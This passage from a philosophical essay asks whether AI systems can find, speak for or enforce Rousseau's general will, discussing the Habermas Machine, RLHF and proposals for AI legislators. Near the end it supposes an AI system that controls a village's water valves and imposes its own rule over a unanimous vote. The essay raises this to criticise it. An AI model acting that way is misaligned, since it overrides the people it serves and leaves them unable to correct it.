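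If 60 households wanted to divide the water by household and 40 by person, and each side could agree on a statement, both views would appear, and the villagers would still have to choose between them. Group-aware consensus would probably drop both views, as it dropped the statements about liberty and the common good, and the villagers would learn only what they already agreed on.

### Deliberating alone

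In *Towards Automating Deliberation* (2025), Palomo Hernández argues that the designers of the Habermas Machine have a very narrow idea of deliberation. They overemphasize agreement and have people write and vote alone, so group members never argue with one another. People only supply opinions and rate statements, while the machine combines their views. Because a language model also generated the questions, Palomo Hernández thinks the AI system helped set the political agenda.

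Rousseau might have objected less to the privacy, since he said that citizens should have no communication with one another while they decide. But all members of a group read the same statement before they vote again, so if it leaves out an important argument, they may all make the same mistake.

The designers value the machine mainly for being quick, fair and usable with large numbers of people. They never meant it to cover every part of deliberation, and they leave live discussion to human moderators or other tools. This is reasonable as long as somebody organises the discussion, but an official who can get an agreed statement in 15 minutes may not see why anyone should spend several weekends discussing the issue.

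Another difficulty is that both systems deal with people as individuals. In ordinary politics, people often work out what they want as members of parties, unions, churches and campaigns, which compete and bargain with each other for years. The losers keep taking part because they have some chance of winning later. Participants in an experiment don't go on dealing with each other afterwards, and a statement they all endorse doesn't commit them to anything.

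David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how doctors, scientists, patients and donor families in the United States argued for about a decade over an algorithm for allocating kidneys to transplant patients. They had different ideas of fairness and strong interests in the outcome. Not everyone was happy with the eventual compromise, but most could accept it. An AI system might have drafted the same compromise in seconds, but the groups probably would not have accepted it before arguing over the alternatives. The case also counts against Rousseau, who saw organised groups mainly as a threat to the general will.

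## Whether an AI system may speak or act for a people

The Habermas Machine's statements had no binding force. But some writers would give the output of AI systems a place in government, and two of them defend the idea with Rousseau's concept of the general will.

### The general will as a database

The Japanese philosopher Hiroki Azuma published *General Will 2.0* in 2011 (English translation 2014). Teraoka (2017), in *Towards the New Democratic Accessibility*, explains that Azuma treats the will of all as a sum of plain numbers and the general will as a sum of vectors, which have direction as well as size. If two people pull a rope in opposite directions with equal force, the numbers add up to twice that force, but the vectors add up to zero. Azuma also takes literally Rousseau's condition that citizens should not communicate. On this reading, finding the general will is a calculation that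 needs no debate.

Azuma thinks that Google already collects the material for a general will. It records what people look for and write online, including wishes they have since forgotten, and Azuma takes these records to show a society's unconscious desires. He doesn't want them to replace politics. People would still deliberate, but within limits set by the records. His early model is the Japanese video site Niconico, where viewers' comments create a mood that speakers have to take into account. Teraoka likes the proposal because it includes people who take no interest in politics and would never join a discussion.

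That is an advantage over a platform such as Polis, which collects opinions only from people who take part. But Azuma suggests reading "general will" loosely as "general desire", and Rousseau counted private desires as part of the will of all. If search records showed that every household in the village wanted more water, there would again be nothing to cancel out.

If an assembly only has to look at the data before it votes, the data are evidence, like a survey. If it may not pass a law that conflicts with them, whoever runs the database has a veto. Azuma wants the data to limit political decisions without determining them, but a veto would still give the operator a share in making law.

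### An impartial third party

In *Political AI and the General Will of Rousseau*, Kim argues that majority voting cannot guarantee the rights of minorities and that most legislation ends in a superficial compromise or a victory for one side. Kim thinks that forming the general will requires a neutral third party, and that advanced AI comes closest to being one. It would gather public opinion and infer new policies from large amounts of data, including court rulings and past successes and failures. If the data can replace the will of the people, Kim writes, an AI system that uses that data can count as a legitimate political power.

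Under Kim's conditions, someone must check that the system collects opinions fairly, that the results reflect what citizens intend, and that these intentions represent the general will. A supervisory body should stop governments or a few companies from monopolising the data, and the system should be able to explain its conclusions. Kim also warns that most people couldn't verify how such a machine works, and that it is impossible to let it determine their lives. This warning is hard to reconcile with calling the machine a legitimate political power.

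The hardest check is whether citizens' intentions represent the general will, since Rousseau gives no objective method for determining this, as Kim concedes. Anyone who had such a method would not need an AI system to find the general will.

Impartiality doesn't entitle an AI system to speak for a people. A judge from another country might listen fairly to everyone in a village and conclude that they should divide its water by person, but that would be her judgment and not the village's will. Rousseau's voters are fair because they have to live under the rules they make, not because they are neutral. An AI system doesn't need the water, so it has no reason to take more than its share, but it also lacks the stake that was supposed to make Rousseau's voters fair.

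### Power can be delegated, but will cannot

Rousseau imagined something much like Kim's third party. In Book II, chapter 7, he writes that finding the best rules for a nation would take a superior intelligence that saw all human passions and felt none of them. In practice the job falls to the lawgiver, an exceptional person who drafts a people's laws but has no right to enact them. Even the decemvirs, the ten men who drew up laws for early Rome, told the people that no proposal could become law without the people's consent. Rousseau requires this consent because only the general will can bind citizens, and nobody can be sure that one person's will agrees with it until the people have voted freely. He adds that the people cannot give up the right to enact laws even if they want to.

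This rule rests on a distinction Rousseau draws in Book II, chapter 1, *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*. A people can transfer power, for example by appointing someone to run the well, but it cannot transfer its will. It may say that it now wants what a certain man wants, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow. Rousseau says that a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people. The villagers could therefore read and adopt a water rule that an AI system had drafted, but they could not vote to adopt every rule the system would propose over the next ten years, especially if its developer kept updating it.

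Rousseau lets silence count as consent, but only while the people are free to oppose what their rulers do. A company can't infer much from the silence of its chatbot's users, who can close their accounts but have no assembly in which to reject its rules.

In Book III, chapter 15, *Deputies or Representatives*, Rousseau applies the same reasoning to parliaments. Deputies are only stewards, and a law that the people have not ratified in person is no law. He thought the English were free only while they were electing members of parliament.

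Software could instead represent each citizen separately. Some researchers have trained language models to predict people's political preferences, so that a model can stand in for each person in a collective decision. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, grant that such proxies might one day follow people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do. But a proxy starts from the preferences a person already has, and that person never has to deal with people who disagree. Lazar and Manuali think dealing with disagreement can change people's preferences and help a general will to form.

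Anyone who accepts parliaments has already relaxed Rousseau's standard, and he doubted that any people could still meet it outside a very small city. But voters can dismiss their deputies, and the deputies live under the laws they pass. Someone who defends AI legislators by pointing to the faults of parliaments would have to find a substitute for both checks.

### A machine that only carries out the law

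Rousseau objects to representation only in lawmaking. In executive power, which applies the law, he says the people "both can and should be represented". In Book III, chapter 1, he describes government as a commission, in which officials use power that belongs to the sovereign and that the sovereign can limit, change or take back whenever it likes. Suppose the villagers vote for 100 litres per household and install a computer that closes each household's valve when it reaches the limit. Rousseau would seem to have no objection, because the computer makes no law.

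The difficulty comes when the law doesn't settle a question, such as whether two families who share a house count as one household or two. If the computer's programmers decide this for every shared house, they have added a clause to the law. A chatbot that applies short principles to millions of conversations raises this problem constantly. In the collective constitutional AI experiment, there was also no law to execute, because the participants never enacted the final list of principles.

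Rousseau worried about officials even when the law was clear. An official has a private will, a will he shares with other officials, and a will he shares with the people. The private will is naturally the strongest and the people's will the weakest, which is the reverse of what a state needs. The company that runs an AI system has its own interests and can build them into the product, even though the computer has no personal interests to serve.

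Rousseau also thought that government becomes more vigorous as fewer people share it, while its will becomes more like a private one. One company's system in every village would be about as concentrated as government can get. He noticed that when several bodies share the work of government, the smaller ones eventually gain the most authority, if only because they get things done faster. Rousseau wanted the sovereign's hold over the government to grow with the government's force, so an AI system's speed is a reason to watch it more closely.

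A system that only executes a law can escape Rousseau's objection, provided that the people made the law, decide the cases it leaves open, and can take the system's power away. They must be able to take it away in practice as well as in law. If a computer controls a village's valves and nobody there remembers how to work them by hand, the right to switch it off is of little use.

### From personal preferences to universal rules

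Many chatbots already follow rules that come from many people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the answer they prefer from several responses to the same prompt. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model. Someone who prefers the blunter of two answers about a lump in the neck has said only which one they would rather read. But combined with thousands of others, that choice can make the chatbot blunt with every frightened person who asks.

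Dai objects to this jump from individual preferences to universal rules, because what people prefer for themselves may not be what they want for everyone. Dai also cites evidence that people judge differently when asked about facts than when asked whether to apply a rule based on those facts.

Dai next distinguishes consenting to a process from agreeing with its result. People who lose an election disagree with the result, but they may have agreed beforehand to let the majority decide. RLHF gives most people no opportunity to consent to the process. The raters agreed to do a job, and the chatbot's users had no part in it. This is why the renewed commitment that Dai takes from Rousseau matters more than the preferences people first expressed.

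Dai's reading differs slightly from Rousseau's account, in which citizens commit themselves by voting and those who lose are still bound. But it fits Book I, chapter 7, where Rousseau says that no fundamental law, not even the social contract, can bind the people as a body, so they can always change their minds. For a chatbot, such commitment would at least require showing people how it behaves across many cases and giving them a real chance to reject that behaviour. Agreeing to the terms of service isn't enough, because someone who refuses loses access without changing the rules.

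People can also commit themselves to a bad rule, so Dai adds an argument from David Estlund's later work. Estlund argues that a democratic decision can be legitimate even when it is mistaken, because it comes from a legitimate procedure, and that the procedure is legitimate partly because it is likely to produce good decisions. Dai would judge AI systems both by whether people take an active and continuing part and by how well their method reaches sound decisions. A panel of experts might do well on the second test while shutting everyone else out. Estlund doesn't think that knowing best gives anyone the right to rule, so accuracy alone would not be enough.

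This is part of Dai's larger argument that AI is the outcome of a political process and not a moral agent. Dai draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who held that a computer has no purposes of its own and calculates a payroll only in the sense that people use it for that purpose. If that is also true of AI systems, they cannot want anything on a people's behalf, and an official who says "the system decided" is attributing the decision to the wrong party.

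### Why a summary should not bind

Revel and Pénigaud would let AI systems summarise what a public thinks, but not make binding decisions. They consider the collective will indeterminate, as their example of the seven voters suggested, and add that people's answers depend on how the question is asked. For example, a secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while an open vote makes them answerable for their choices. If the two give different results, neither is obviously the people's real will. A summary is therefore one reasonable picture among several, which they compare to a compass because it helps people find their way without prescribing a route.

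Elections have the same problem and their results are still binding, so this can't be the whole argument. Revel and Pénigaud say the difference is that anyone can understand a count in which each person has one vote. Hardly anyone can tell how a language model weighed thousands of comments, and people can't give informed consent to a procedure they don't understand. Lazar and Manuali argue that after a fair count, the losers can see why they lost, which gives them some reason to accept the result. If a language model decides against them, they can't even be sure that nobody manipulated it.

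Summaries can also be wrong. Lazar and Manuali mention researchers who used language models to summarise public comments to a US government agency and found that the summaries subtly but significantly changed the comments' meaning. Models may miss points that only a few people make, such as a minority's warning that a policy would seriously harm them. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, and developers can publish the rule that combines the results.

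A better model would do less to answer the objection about responsibility. Revel and Pénigaud point out that language models can produce a plausible justification for almost anything but aren't liable for what follows. An official who relies on a model's summary can be held liable, which is a good reason to make the official put their own name to the decision.

Both papers describe better uses outside formal decision-making. An AI system could show people common ground that party loyalties hide, and let them judge whether its summary reflects their views. It could also help them find information and hold leaders to account. Lazar and Manuali add that democratic safeguards matter much more when a state uses force than when a company sets a chatbot's manners. Still, advice with no legal force can become binding in practice. If a mayor publishes an AI summary of "what the village wants" every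 morning, councillors may find it hard to vote against it.

AI may also change the will that such a summary is supposed to report. In *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, Tallent (2025) argues that AI erodes the general will by privatising public debate, individualising practices, eroding personal and collective will, and creating a risk of technological despotism. Tallent is particularly concerned that a few large companies control these systems. This is a difficulty for Azuma, because a company that records people's searches also influences what they find.

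Tallent's proposed remedies begin with education and wider public attention to AI issues, so that a general will can form again. Public participation platforms would then let people express it. Tallent also wants the public to take part in choices about AI, as a renewal of the social contract. This order seems right, because a platform without the education might mostly collect opinions that the companies' products had helped to shape.

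### Forced to be free

The danger is greatest when someone claims the right to enforce the general will and so, in Rousseau's phrase (Book I, chapter 7), to force people to be free. Rousseau claimed that people who give themselves to all give themselves to nobody. The French-Swiss writer Benjamin Constant objected in 1815 that the sovereign has to let somebody act for it, so in practice people give themselves to whoever acts in the name of all.

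The historian Jacob Talmon argued in 1952 that Rousseau helped found what he called totalitarian democracy. If the general will is a truth that exists whether or not people see it, those who think they see it may feel entitled to force it on everyone else. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, cite the philosopher Isaiah Berlin for a similar worry, that the general will is ambiguous enough to serve as a pretext for suppressing dissent.

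These critics can cite Rousseau himself. He says that the community may claim only as much of a person's goods and liberty as it needs, but he makes the sovereign the sole judge of how much that is. He also writes, in Book II, chapter 6, that individuals must be compelled to bring their wills into line with their reason.

Defenders of a democratic reading can point to the rest of the sentence about forcing people to be free, where Rousseau explains that the arrangement secures each citizen "against all personal dependence". If one household ignores the 100-litre limit, its neighbours depend on its goodwill for their water. Enforcing the limit protects them from that household, and protects that household from any other that would do the same. The law must also bind everyone equally. Above all, only a free vote can establish what the general will is, so Talmon's enlightened few have no right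 to force anybody.

This is a better answer to Talmon than to Constant. Somebody still has to enforce the law, and a majority can pass a law that applies to everyone but harms only some people, such as a ban on a practice that only one religion requires. Constant wanted individual rights that no sovereign could override. Rousseau's limits are weaker because the sovereign judges for itself whether it has kept to them.

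A machine that supposedly knows the people's will better than they do would take away the best part of the democratic reply, that the citizens themselves decide. A vote among Rousseau's citizens can show only that a minority was mistaken, while a machine's verdict could imply that the majority, or even everyone, was mistaken. Suppose all 100 households vote to divide the water by household, and an AI system reports that their real will is to divide it by person. On the transcendent reading of the general will, the report could be correct. If it is only advice, the villagers can discuss it and vote again. If the system also controls the valves and imposes its own rule, it overrides a decision they all made and so represents none of them.

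Revel and Pénigaud think that even willing obedience to a machine would be dangerous. People normally authorise their rulers on conditions, and can withdraw their support if they think the rulers have judged badly. But if everyone regards a machine as superintelligent, nobody seems qualified to say that it has judged badly, and its authority becomes unconditional. People who disagreed with it might assume they were wrong.

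Letting people vote on each of the machine's proposals would help, but Rousseau's lawgiver shows how a vote can fail to protect them. The people don't yet understand the reasons for good laws, so the lawgiver can't persuade them by argument and instead tells them the laws come from the gods. Rousseau admired the great lawgivers who did this, though he added that any man can "buy an oracle". People who believe a proposal comes from a god, or from a machine that is never wrong, may all vote for it without judging whether it is good for them.
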